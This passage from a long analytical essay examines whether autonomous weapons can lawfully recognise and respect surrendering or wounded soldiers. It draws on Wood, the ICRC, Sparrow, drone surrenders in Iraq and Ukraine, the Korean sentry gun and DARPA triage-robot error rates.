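Wood replies that the commander doesn't break the rule at launch, because he directs the drone at a military objective, the command centre, with the same intention as if he had dropped the bomb. The drone may not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, but the bomb can't tell them apart at all. Wood argues that the drone doesn't break the rule when it fires either. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", and in his view only an agent can act, whereas a weapon can only "execute processes" on somebody's behalf. He thinks this is true even of weapons that use machine learning, whose behaviour is harder to predict. A commander can make them more predictable by restricting what they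 may engage, and must then judge whether they are predictable enough for the mission.

### Is the mistaken shooting a breach?

Part of this reply is convincing. The commander does not want the cleaners dead and gains nothing from their deaths. If he sent a platoon to storm the building, he would also expect his soldiers to shoot some civilians by mistake, and few people would say that he had made civilians the object of his attack. If the bomb and the drone really are his only options, a secretary in the building is safer if he chooses the drone.

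But it is less convincing to say that the commander directs the drone at the command centre. The bomb kills people by destroying the building they are in, whereas the drone leaves the building standing and shoots them one at a time, so the building only determines where it looks for them. If the drone's targets are people, the rules about targeting people should apply to each one, including the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. There is plenty of doubt when a system recognises weapons with only medium reliability, since it could mistake a broom for a weapon.

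The drone might also fail Schmitt and Thurnher's test for anti-personnel weapons designed for cities. They don't say how well such a weapon must distinguish civilians from combatants, but killing three of the five civilians in a building, or five of ten, seems a poor performance for one meant to operate among civilians. If the drone fails the test, it is unlawful in that role even when the only alternative is a bomb that would kill more people.

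Wood's description suggests a better way to use the drone. He expects it to kill every soldier because it recognises combat dress, while the mistakes he describes come from its attempts to recognise weapons. If the commander could set it to fire only at people in combat dress, it should still kill the soldiers and spare most of the cleaners. His duty to minimise civilian harm would then require that setting. The commander might also have somebody fly the drone by remote control and look at what the cleaner was holding. Wood excludes such options by giving the commander only two weapons, which is fair in a thought experiment. But his example then shows only that the drone is better than the bomb, not that shooting three to five civilians by mistake is lawful when the commander could have prevented it.

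Wood acknowledges that some scholars, and by his account the International Criminal Court, would object to the bomb too, because the commander can't destroy the building without killing the civilians inside. He answers that this view would let an army protect any command post by filling it with hostages. This is a good reason to accept some expected civilian deaths near a target, but it doesn't settle whether it is acceptable for a weapon to target civilians by mistake.

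The example also leaves out surrender, which is a problem for the drone but not for the bomb. The bomb kills everyone at once, so nobody has time to give up. The drone is better for the civilians, but it presumably moves from room to room, and soldiers who hear shooting down the corridor may drop their weapons before it reaches them. Wood expects it to kill them all, though he accepts elsewhere that a weapon guaranteed to leave no survivors would be unlawful. The limit of twenty deaths cannot justify killing soldiers who surrender, because proportionality is about expected harm to civilians and sets no acceptable number of deaths among surrendering soldiers.

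### The ICRC's answer: assess every possible strike

The ICRC agrees with Wood about who decides. Its position paper says that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even though some supporters of autonomous weapons describe the weapons as making decisions. But the ICRC derives a demanding duty from this premise:

1. Each time the weapon selects and strikes a person or object, this is a separate attack, and it must comply with all the rules on attacks.
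2. Humans must determine whether each attack is lawful.
3. Nobody intervenes after activation, so they must do this by the time they activate the weapon. The ICRC therefore treats every attack as starting at activation, and it points out that a treaty on landmines applies several rules about attacks from the moment somebody lays a mine.
4. The user doesn't know who or what will trigger a strike. He therefore has to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes he could reasonably foresee.
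5. He can do this only if strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

A commander can often meet this duty for a military radar, but the ICRC thinks he can hardly ever meet it for people, whose status can change within seconds. It also warns that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because attackers must do everything feasible to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher rely heavily on settings chosen in advance, but if nobody is watching the attack, nobody can notice that the target is unlawful.

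The two sides contradict each other directly over vehicles. Wood thinks that using an anti-tank weapon that might strike construction machinery by mistake could still be lawful if destroying the tanks were important enough and no more discriminating weapon were available. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, however valuable the troop carriers are. By that reasoning, the drone in Urban HQ would be unlawful, while the bomb, which kills more of the same civilians, might be lawful. The ICRC could avoid this awkward result only by finding a reason to forbid the bomb too.

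The ICRC's duty is also too strict, taken literally. A gunner can't guarantee that nobody will surrender while his shell is in the air, so a duty covering "any and all possible strikes" would rule out much ordinary artillery fire. Limiting the duty to foreseeable changes doesn't help much, because surrender is always foreseeable when infantry fight. When the ICRC applies its own rule to people, it uses the more workable standard of a "significant risk" of violations. But a commander can't tell whether a risk is significant without estimating how often the weapon will go wrong, which is what Wood wants him to do.

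### Whether an error rate can judge a man

Suppose tests have shown that two of every hundred enemy soldiers the vehicle fires on in trench fighting are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight (an invented figure). The officer knows this, considers it acceptable and sends the vehicle. It comes round the bend and kills the man who has lowered his rifle, who was in fact surrendering or too badly hurt to fight.

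On Wood's view, the officer's judgement covers this man's death. The officer judged the whole operation on the information he had, and he could not have known anything about this man in particular. On the ICRC's view, whether this strike was lawful is a separate question. The officer can't settle it with the error rate, which lets him estimate how many protected men the vehicle will kill but not whether this man is one of them. The two sides agree that people make the judgement before the weapon strikes, but they disagree about whether estimating the weapon's error rate counts as judging each case in which it will fire.

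The example of artillery supports Wood's argument, because gunners who shell a trench don't judge each man in it either. The ICRC could reply that a gunner at least chooses where and when his shell will land. This difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks when an autonomous weapon strikes soon after launch.

The claim that the judgement stays with the commander leaves out the judgements that infantry make. An officer who sends a platoon into a trench, like one who launches an autonomous weapon, judges in advance and in general terms, but each soldier must then look at the man in front of him and decide whether he may shoot. If an autonomous vehicle replaces the platoon, the officer still makes his judgement, but nobody makes the soldier's. Schmitt and Thurnher say that what may change with autonomous weapons is the stage at which people make their subjective judgements. That works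 for questions somebody can answer early, such as how many civilian deaths destroying a tank would justify. But nobody can decide before launch whether a particular man is surrendering, because he hasn't done anything yet.

One way to fill this gap is to let the machine make the second judgement. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions require a particular analysis but do not require a human to carry it out. He thinks future weapons may do this analysis as well as people or better. The ICRC points out that some of these rules are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which it takes to mean human beings. Jensen replies that states hold widely different views and have not agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. His position is coherent but differs from Wood's,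 because if the machine does the analysis that the rifleman used to do, it is hard to maintain that nobody has delegated a judgement to it.

### Care owed to a particular person

Sparrow gives a moral reason for somebody to judge each case. He considers the view that whoever authorises the launch is responsible for it, and that the launch is acceptable if the chance of striking someone who has surrendered is low enough. The commander would estimate that chance by combining how often the weapon fails to recognise surrender with how likely it is to meet someone surrendering. Sparrow doubts that launching on the basis of such an estimate always counts as taking reasonable precautions.

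Sparrow's doubt depends on whom the attacker owes the precautions to. If the attacker has only a general duty to keep wrongful deaths down, a careful estimate may fulfil it. But if he owes the precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake, somebody should have considered whether *this* man had surrendered, and nobody did. Sparrow does not settle which account is right. The treaty's list of precautions is mainly about protecting civilians, so it gives Sparrow's suggestion little direct support, but his argument is about ethics.

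Medicine offers a rough parallel. A doctor may know that a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand and reasonably decide to use it in her clinic. She should still ask each patient about allergies before giving it, and the low overall rate would not excuse her if she didn't. But if a patient arrives unconscious and alone, she can't ask, and she may have to rely on the rate. In the same way, a duty to the man in the trench would count against removing a check that somebody could have made, as an army does if it sends the vehicle in place of a rifleman, or in place of an operator watching through its camera. The duty would not forbid every weapon whose user can't see him.

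Sparrow also thinks that a commander who uses such a weapon over a long period may come close to denial of quarter. The commander doesn't intend to kill people who surrender, and may wish the weapon recognised them better. But he knows, or should know, that some of them will get no real chance to surrender. Whether this violates the ban depends on whether armies must protect the opportunity to surrender or only refrain from deliberately denying it. Attackers generally don't have to invite the enemy to surrender before they open fire, which makes the weaker reading plausible. But shooting someone who has surrendered is different from failing to offer him the chance.

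## What happens when soldiers surrender to uncrewed machines

Sparrow feared that soldiers facing an autonomous weapon would get no real chance to surrender. There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone surrendering to one. Soldiers have surrendered to drones since 1991, and more recently to ground robots, but in those cases a person was watching through the machine's camera.

### Bedsheets on Faylaka Island

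During the Gulf War of 1991, the American battleship USS Missouri shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, using a small reconnaissance drone called a Pioneer to see where the shells fell. Soon afterwards another battleship, USS Wisconsin, sent over its own Pioneer. According to the US Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, the drone's crew flew it low so that the Iraqis would hear the engine and know that the ship was targeting them. The Iraqis signalled with handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets that they wanted to surrender. The crew understood the signal but didn't know how to respond, so they called the ship's captain to ask. American ground troops captured the men later, according to the National Air and Space Museum, which describes this as the first surrender to an uncrewed aircraft.

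The Navy adds that people on the ground tried to signal to every Pioneer unit at some point, "possibly" to surrender. So even a person watching could not always tell what they meant, and the Navy does not say what happened to them.

### The helicopter crew that asked a lawyer

The Apache that killed two insurgents near Baghdad in February 2007 had its crew on board, but the lawyer's advice that people cannot surrender to an aircraft would cover drones too. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011), which draws on the leaked log, the crew first fired on the men after a mortar attack. After reporting the surrender and receiving the lawyer's advice, they fired a missile, missed, and followed the men to a shack. The crew then got approval to attack the shack and killed both men, according to Channel 4 News' *Iraq's secret war logs*.

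The fuller log entry that Common Dreams (2010) printed shows that the men had got back into the truck and driven on north before the crew received clearance to fire. Adam Roberts rejected the lawyer's advice, but according to the University of Oxford's *Adam Roberts comments on legality of armed forces killing surrendering targets*, he said that because the men had driven on, the crew might legitimately have suspected them of meaning to rejoin the fight. Claude Bruderlein, a specialist in humanitarian policy at Harvard, told the Bureau that if the log was accurate, the crew and the officer who cleared them to fire were guilty of war crimes.

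On either view, when the men first got out, the crew easily recognised that they wanted to surrender. The crew reported this correctly and then acted on a false rule. A weapon that recognised surrender perfectly would also have killed the men if somebody had programmed it with that rule.

Other American crews in Iraq did accept surrenders. In January 2007 a helicopter fired eight rockets at a truck, two men got out and surrendered to the helicopter, and troops on the ground detained them. The Bureau found further cases in which no troops were nearby and the helicopter stayed overhead until some arrived. But it also found a case from July 2004 in which footage shows a man leaving his car with his hands behind his head, apparently surrendering, and an Apache opening fire on him. The official log of that attack contains no mention of his hands, so anyone counting failed surrenders from the logs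 alone would miss him.

### How Russians came to surrender to quadcopters

In late November 2022, Ukraine's armed forces released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and nervously followed a drone to troops of the 54th Mechanized Brigade. Nobody had planned this, a Ukrainian spokesman says in Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone*. Within weeks the Ukrainian General Staff had turned the idea into a procedure and published a video explaining it. Ukraine's National Resistance Center, which belongs to the defence ministry, and Business Insider give the steps:

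1. The soldier contacts a surrender hotline called "I Want to Live", which gives him a place and a time.
2. He waits there until a quadcopter appears, looks at it and raises his arms.
3. The drone moves up and down a few metres in reply.
4. It flies at walking pace towards Ukrainian positions, and he follows it.
5. If its battery runs out, he waits for another drone and follows that one.

By December 2022 "more than a handful" of Russians had surrendered to drones, according to the spokesman, who would not give a number.

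The best-documented surrender to a drone was not arranged in advance. On 9 May 2023, the Russian conscript Ruslan Anitin was in a trench at Bakhmut with an armed Ukrainian drone above him. He threw his rifle aside and raised his crossed arms, according to Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023). A Ukrainian official quoted in Boing Boing's *Amazing video of Russian soldier surrendering to drone in Ukraine* (2023) said he also made a pleading motion and seemed to offer to tear the insignia from his shoulder. The Ukrainians dropped him a note telling him to surrender and follow the drone. He pointed to himself and shook his head, which an observer might have taken for a refusal. But he followed the drone to a Ukrainian position, where he knelt and took off his helmet and body armour.

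*Ukrainians were 'ready to eliminate' Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* (McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych) reports that the unit had a drone with explosives ready to kill Anitin. Its commander, Yuriy Fedorenko, said they changed their minds because Anitin had thrown away his weapon and gestured that he would surrender. The pilot gave the Wall Street Journal a different reason: "I still felt sorry for him." Orwell similarly chose not to shoot a soldier who was holding up his trousers, but that soldier was still a lawful target. Anitin had disarmed and begged for his life, so the law probably protected him already, whether or not the pilot pitied him.

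Journalists interviewed both the pilot and the prisoner, Anitin, so this evidence is better than most. But a guard was present when Anitin spoke, and CNN (McCluskey et al.) had seen only an edited video with music.

Surrendering to a drone was dangerous for Anitin even after the drone stopped being a threat. Fedorenko said that Anitin's own side fired at his back as he walked, according to Ukrinform's *Russian soldier surrenders to Ukraine's drone near Bakhmut* (2023), though the only sources for this are Ukrainian officers. Drones also can't lead away soldiers who are unable to walk. Fakty reports that two of Anitin's comrades, both seriously wounded, killed themselves.

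Operators kept using notes. Business Insider's *Video shows a Russian soldier surrendering by following written instructions* (2024) describes a Ukrainian military video of a soldier crouching with raised hands beside a wrecked armoured vehicle and a dead or injured man. The drone's note had instructions to "follow the bird across the field".

### Captures with ground robots

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers without using infantry (Kyiv Independent, *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops*, 2025). The brigade had attacked a fortified position in the Kharkiv region with flying drones and with ground robots carrying explosives. Another robot was approaching a ruined dugout when the Russians inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position,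 Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, 2025). The Ukrainians read the message through a drone's camera, and flying drones led the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. Infantry entered the position only afterwards (Euromaidan Press, *First battlefield capitulation to robots*). All of these details come from the brigade itself.

In January 2026 a Ukrainian company, DevDroid, released footage of three Russians surrendering to one of its robots, which carried a machine gun. According to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026), they walked up to it one at a time, took off their gear and lay down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot "autonomous" and describes the capture as the first of its kind. But Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*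 and the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* both describe the robot as remotely operated. A person was therefore watching the three men and deciding whether to shoot, so the case is not evidence that an autonomous weapon can accept a surrender.

Ukrainian officials say such captures have become common. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has claimed that more than a hundred Russians surrendered because of drones during the winter of 2025–26. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* reports that in several of these cases, operators kept the men in view and directed them until troops could take them into custody. President Zelensky has also spoken of Russians surrendering to robots, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* notes that it is unclear which of some 22,000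 robot missions he meant.

### More than 250 prisoners

The largest claim comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the Donetsk region. At the end of September 2026, Ukraine said the operation's third phase had led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that during one assault the Ukrainians dropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. People in distant command centres controlled the robots, which attacked from an unexpected direction. *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) also describes the robots as remote-controlled.

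The robots may have helped to bring about the surrenders, but hunger and encirclement probably did more. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), Petro Horbatenko, chief of staff of the corps that ran the operation, said the Russians were completely surrounded and had nothing left to eat or drink. He said whole units came out in an organised way with their officers, apparently on their commanders' orders. He did not describe what signal they gave, or say that anyone surrendered to a robot. In the Ukrainian video, soldiers guard the prisoners as they walk through a forest in single file. So the figure of 250 is weak evidence of how people surrender to machines.

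CNN could not verify the video or the Ukrainian claims. The claims have some support from prominent Russian military bloggers, who demanded answers about the failures of command and supply behind the surrenders. Horbatenko says Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering. Fedorenko made a similar claim in 2023, but both claims rest on the word of one side about its enemy.

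### What the operators contributed

Most of these soldiers improvised. Raised hands are a standard signal of surrender, but bedsheets, crossed arms, an offer to tear off insignia and a message on a sheet of cardboard are not. To act on the cardboard message, somebody had to read it and accept that its writer spoke for everyone in the dugout. At Goose Green, the British lieutenant discovered that a white flag did not mean everyone within range was surrendering.

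The operators also answered Anitin. His gestures left it unclear what he was willing to do, so they told him what to do next and watched whether he did it. By following the drone, he gave much clearer evidence of surrender than any gesture could have, and largely met Buchan's requirement that a person who surrenders must submit to his captor. In the Lieber Institute's *The "I Want to Live" Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023), David Wallace and Shane Reeves of the US Military Academy similarly argue that a Russian who has phoned the hotline and gone back to his unit is still a lawful target until he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it.

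The crew apparently gave the two insurgents in Iraq no instructions. The men may have driven off because they thought their surrender had been refused, or because they were frightened. If the crew had ordered them to lie down beside the truck, they could have shown whether they meant to surrender.

Engineers could build an autonomous machine that dropped a note to a surrendering soldier, bobbed up and down, and then flew slowly towards friendly lines. But a weapon that can only fire or hold its fire cannot do this, and neither can a drone that destroys itself when it strikes. An autonomous machine would also have to interpret the soldier's response, even if he shook his head and then came along anyway.

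The people who surrendered presumably believed that somebody was watching. Anitin pleaded with a pilot he could not see, and the men in the dugout wrote a message for someone to read. Soldiers who thought nobody was watching the camera feed might run, hide or shoot instead, but the record does not show which they would do.

No one can work out from these cases how often surrender to a machine fails. Armies and manufacturers like to publish videos of prisoners walking to safety, but an operator who has killed a man with his hands up has a strong reason to keep the footage private. The clearest failures, from 2004 and 2007, became public because someone leaked the material.

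### If nobody can take the prisoner

American doctrine gives some support to the view, which Sparrow drew from Coleman, that nobody can surrender unless a unit is present to accept it. As Wallace and Reeves explain, under the US Department of Defense's manual a surrender takes effect only if the other side can feasibly accept it. In the manual's example, a soldier in an infantry assault throws down his weapon fifty metres from the enemy's defences. He can't reasonably expect the defenders to accept his surrender while the rest of his unit is still attacking them. The manual also treats surrender to an aircraft as a question of feasibility. But it doesn't allow an army to refuse surrenders because prisoners would be inconvenient or difficult to guard.

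Bruderlein argues that the protection of soldiers who surrender does not depend on whether the enemy can capture them. If soldiers could kill everyone they were unable to detain, he told the Bureau, it would be "the end of the principle". Buchan's description of the law supports him, because the law forbids attacks on people who have surrendered but does not require anyone to detain them.

Much of this disagreement goes away if accepting a surrender means ceasing to attack. The defenders in the manual's example can't safely spare one man in the middle of a charge, but a drone operator usually can, because he is somewhere else and risks only the drone. If accepting a surrender meant taking the person into custody, an army could escape the rule just by sending machines with no troops behind them.

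Machines can also do more to help take prisoners than they could when Sparrow wrote in 2015. Drones have led men across the front line. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reports that, after Ukrainian forces captured a man, a ground robot carried him away from the front line. In the accounts that describe how a capture ended, soldiers were waiting to take custody.

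Suppose a man surrenders to a machine, it flies away, and no soldiers come. An hour later he is alone, with his rifle lying in the mud. If he picks it up and starts fighting again, he loses his protection, but Sparrow thinks he has done nothing wrong, provided he waited a reasonable time. This seems right. A prisoner of war who escapes and rejoins his army cannot lawfully be punished for the escape if the enemy recaptures him, and it would be strange to hold someone who was never captured to a stricter standard. But if the man surrendered intending to go back to his rifle, his surrender was a trick and could amount to perfidy.

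What counts as a reasonable time is unclear. The Ukrainian procedure addresses one situation by telling the soldier to wait if the drone's battery fails. Waiting is dangerous if autonomous weapons are operating nearby. Another weapon may find him in enemy uniform, with his arms lowered from fatigue, and it will have no record of his surrender unless the first drone's operators have passed that on. A human soldier arriving then could also mistake him for someone still fighting, but could shout to ask whether he was surrendering.

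### Helpless before a stronger machine

Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that some soldiers would be protected from powerful machines even if they never tried to surrender. Wood also thinks that a surrendering soldier must make himself clear, but this argument relies on a different part of Article 41, which protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party".

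Umbrello and Wood's main example, set in the 1991 Gulf War, is a column of American or allied tanks that meets an Iraqi platoon in empty desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no anti-tank weapons, and apparently no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood think these men, though healthy and armed, are arguably out of the fight already because they cannot harm their enemy. The tank crews would not have to capture them, and could drive past or order them to throw down their rifles, but would not be allowed to simply open fire.

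The obvious objection to protecting every helpless enemy is that it would make superior force unusable. Armies spend heavily on aircraft, artillery and armour so that they can hit enemies who can't hit back. Under such a rule, a bomber could attack only people able to shoot it down.

Umbrello and Wood answer by distinguishing defenceless soldiers from powerless ones. Suppose infantry are walking beside the tanks. The Iraqis have even less hope of winning, but they can now kill somebody, so they are not powerless and the tanks may fire. An autonomous Reaper drone flying alone over an armed company in the hills should arguably not attack, but it may do so if it is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground nearby. Aircraft supporting troops in contact with the enemy could therefore operate as before. So could an army fighting its way into a city, because even outmatched defenders can harm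 civilians there.

This defends much of the argument from superior force, but not all of it. The company in the hills may be unable to hurt the drone today and still attack a village or an outpost tomorrow. Umbrello and Wood consider a similar case, a train carrying tanks and their crews to a distant front, which everyone agrees an enemy may bomb. They admit they have no direct response to it, but point out that the law is not fully consistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. That is true, but it's a weak reason to extend protection to healthy soldiers with rifles.

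The treaty's wording raises another difficulty. It refers to the power of an adverse *party*, meaning a side in the war, but the examples compare the Iraqis with one column of tanks and the company with one drone. Men who are harmless to a particular machine may be very dangerous to the rest of the army that sent it. On Buchan's account, attackers need not offer even hopelessly outgunned opponents a chance to surrender, so being outgunned can't be enough by itself to protect them. The tank example is also hard to reconcile with Wood's own later view that anyone neither captured nor incapacitated can choose to go on fighting.

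Umbrello and Wood say that the Iraqis need not be considered out of the fight, and that reasonable people will disagree about when one side is in the other's power. They claim more firmly that the answer depends on what each side can do to the other, not just on whether a man is armed or wounded. If so, no single setting would be right for every autonomous weapon, or even for one weapon throughout a battle. An armoured robot might have to spare people whom a flimsy quadcopter could attack, because a rifleman can shoot down a quadcopter. In 2021 they thought it technically implausible to program a weapon to make such comparisons, and concluded that commanders must be able to change its targeting rules as the situation changed.

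A narrower version of their argument would barely restrict the use of superior force. It would protect someone who can't harm anyone on the other side, now or in the near future, and who has no realistic way of leaving. Anitin was close to that position after he threw away his rifle with an armed drone above him. In the trench, if a squad was following the vehicle, the soldier with the lowered rifle could still kill one of them and would be a lawful target until he surrendered or proved to be incapacitated. If the vehicle was alone, its armour could stop his bullets, and his way out was blocked, he might be protected even before he made any signal.

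## How well machines recognise surrender and injury, and how well they would have to

The vehicle can spare the soldier in the trench only if it can detect whether he is surrendering, wounded or cornered. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether a machine could do that, with very few measurements. There seems to be no published test of how often any machine recognises surrender in combat. The closest public evidence concerns a sentry gun on the Korean border and rescue robots that search for injured people.

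### The Korean sentry gun

Software can now easily tell raised arms from lowered ones in a clear video. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood makes the stronger claim that machines can "reliably" recognise surrender. As evidence that some weapons already do so, he cites a BBC feature and an essay, both from 2015, about the South Korean sentry guns.

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It has low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software, and can spot a person two miles away by day or one mile at night. It can call out a warning and recognise "surrender motions", such as someone dropping a weapon and raising their hands. If the person doesn't surrender, it can fire its machine gun at them from up to 800 metres away.

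Velez-Green gives no test, error rate or source for the gun's surrender feature. The gun may never have been an autonomous weapon. He cites reports that it can select and fire on targets while an operator stands by to switch it off, but its maker, Samsung Techwin, says it cannot fire automatically.

If the feature does work, it does so under unusually easy conditions. The zone is a fortified strip with no civilians in it, so Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat every human there as an enemy. Its cameras watch the same ground every day, and an intruder who has heard the warning knows that a gun is pointing at him and can guess what he has to do. By contrast, the soldier in the trench has had no warning, and the vehicle has never been around that bend before. The essay is fair evidence that engineers thought about surrender and built a detector for it, but very weak evidence that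 the detector is reliable, even in Korea.

Other papers propose similar features. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests that weapons should use a drone's ordinary or infrared video to work out whether someone is surrendering, wounded or unarmed, and inform the operator if possible. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes problems such as recognising basic signs of surrender as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example is software that finds red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. Red crosses are much easier to recognise than surrender because armies paint them to look the same everywhere, whereas people surrender in whatever way they can.

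### Robots that look for the injured

Engineers have published far more about recognising injury than about recognising surrender. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run the Triage Challenge since 2024, a contest in which teams send drones and ground robots to find casualties and report their condition. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes two courses that imitate battle, Open Battlefield and Convoy Ambush, where robots had up to thirty minutes to work without human help.

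*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's system for finding and assessing casualties. Software on a drone detects people from above, using an ordinary camera by day and a thermal camera at night. It treats sightings within two metres of each other as the same person and sends the location to a ground robot. The robot stops near the casualty and, once a human user confirms its position, records him for ten to fifteen seconds. Software estimates his heart rate from tiny changes in the colour of his skin, or from radar, and an image-and-text AI model looks for wounds. The robot can also play instructions through a loudspeaker and record the casualty's reply.

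*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed error rates for the team's robots in the contest's first round. The robots assessed 20 casualties, a mixture of volunteers and lifelike manikins, amid fog, dust and background noise. Some casualties lay under debris or inside vehicles. The robots had to report nine things about each casualty. On their own, the robots' detectors produced an answer in only 31 per cent of cases, and the correct answer in 14 per cent.

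The team then added a Bayesian network, a web of probabilities in which one finding raises or lowers the odds of another. Three specialists in emergency medicine supplied the links, because there was no standard public dataset of such scenes from which a system could learn them. For example, the network gives a casualty with a head wound a 70 per cent chance of having closed eyes. With its help the robots answered in 95 per cent of cases and were right in 53 per cent. The results that matter most for deciding whether someone can still fight are these:

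| | Detectors alone: correct answers out of those attempted | With the network: correct answers out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 of 12 | 12 |
| Difficulty breathing | 5 of 6 | 16 |
| Injury to the arms | 3 of 14 | 8 |
| Eyes open or closed | 0 of 1 | 8 |
| Speech | 3 of 8 | 7 |
| Movement | 0 of 0 | 8 |

The detectors never produced an answer about movement. All nineteen of the later answers were inferred from other signs, and eleven were wrong. Someone choosing at random among the four permitted answers would have got about five right. A medic with too many patients may well prefer an educated guess to a blank, but guesses of this kind would be dangerous in a weapon, because the network infers what is usual for people with a given injury, while a particular man's legal protection depends on what he can still do. The result for arms matters for a soldier who has lowered his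 rifle because his arm no longer works, since these robots would have described his injury correctly less than half the time.

Robots have improved since that first round, and the contest has become harder. DARPA's *Systems Competition* describes the 2025 event, which simulated a night ambush and the crash of a military transport plane. Teams had to operate with full autonomy in smoke and darkness, with flashing lights and gunfire sounds. Some casualties were walking about, and others lay under rubble or with their limbs across one another. Teams lost two points for a wrong answer about whether someone was alert. DARPA lists each team's total but gives no maximum score or error rates for individual signs, so the totals rank the teams without showing how often each was wrong.

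The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge took place in Texas in November 2026. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, teams had to pass separate tests of finding people, assessing them quickly and describing their injuries and alertness, and they lost points for reporting casualties who weren't there. Those who qualified then worked alongside medics. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that a University of Maryland team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million prize with its own drones and three four-legged robots. The scene was an open-air market after a simulated tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, and others were walking around asking for help. The range of conditions was impressive, but a team could win and still make many mistakes.

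### From triage to targeting

Even perfect triage would not settle whom a weapon may attack, because the legal test is whether someone can still defend himself, not how badly he is hurt. The contest's questions about alertness come closest to that test, since someone who does not open his eyes, speak or move is probably unable to defend himself. But in the results from Rusiecki and colleagues, the robots did badly on those signs.

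Casualties in the contest also have no reason to deceive the robots. On a battlefield, some people lie still so that they can shoot at a robot when it comes close, and some pretend to be hurt so that it will go away. *ATRACT* (2026), which proposes a drone for assessing wounded soldiers under human oversight, says that systems for civilian disasters cannot fully deal with injury and immobility on the battlefield.

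Mistakes in triage also have different consequences from mistakes in targeting. The rules for the final (DARPA, 2026) set out a long-term plan in which machines pick out casualties for "urgent hands-on evaluation by medical personnel", so a medic would soon discover that a robot had reported a healthy man as badly wounded. Nobody would examine a wounded man whom an autonomous weapon had classed as fit to fight before it fired on him.

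Some of the technology would still be useful on a weapon. An armed vehicle could use the loudspeaker and microphone to tell the soldier in the trench to drop his rifle, then wait for his response. It would have time to do this if, as Arkin hopes, a machine can delay firing for a few seconds. A drone several hundred metres up could not easily do the same, and it could not stay beside a man for fifteen seconds to measure his pulse.

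A proper test of surrender recognition would not be hard to design. An army could film people surrendering, retreating, taking cover, lying wounded and faking each of these, in daylight, darkness and smoke, from the heights and angles of its weapons' sensors. It could then test the machine and soldiers on the same footage, recording missed surrenders separately from fighters wrongly spared. Armies or manufacturers may have done this in secret. Until somebody publishes the results, claims that machines can or can't recognise surrender reliably are mostly guesses.

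### Three standards

If a machine recognised 95 per cent of the people who were surrendering in such a test, it would still be unclear whether that was good enough. Sparrow describes three possible standards and says that the choice between them depends partly on one's moral theory.

The least demanding standard is what he calls the empirical standard of human warfighters. A machine meets it by recognising surrender about as well as soldiers do in the field, including those who are careless or don't check. Arkin has defended this standard for targeting in general. It suits consequentialists, who judge acts and rules by their results. Once a machine does as well as soldiers, sending it in their place leads to no more deaths among those who surrender, and any further improvement saves lives.

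The reasonable expectation standard compares the machine with a conscientious soldier who makes every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered. Armies already expect this of their troops, although the troops often fall short. Sparrow thinks that people who base the rule of distinction on duties or rights, as Kantians do, should insist on at least this standard. If they accepted less, they would imply that an army owes a surrendering soldier less care when it sends a robot than when it sends a person.

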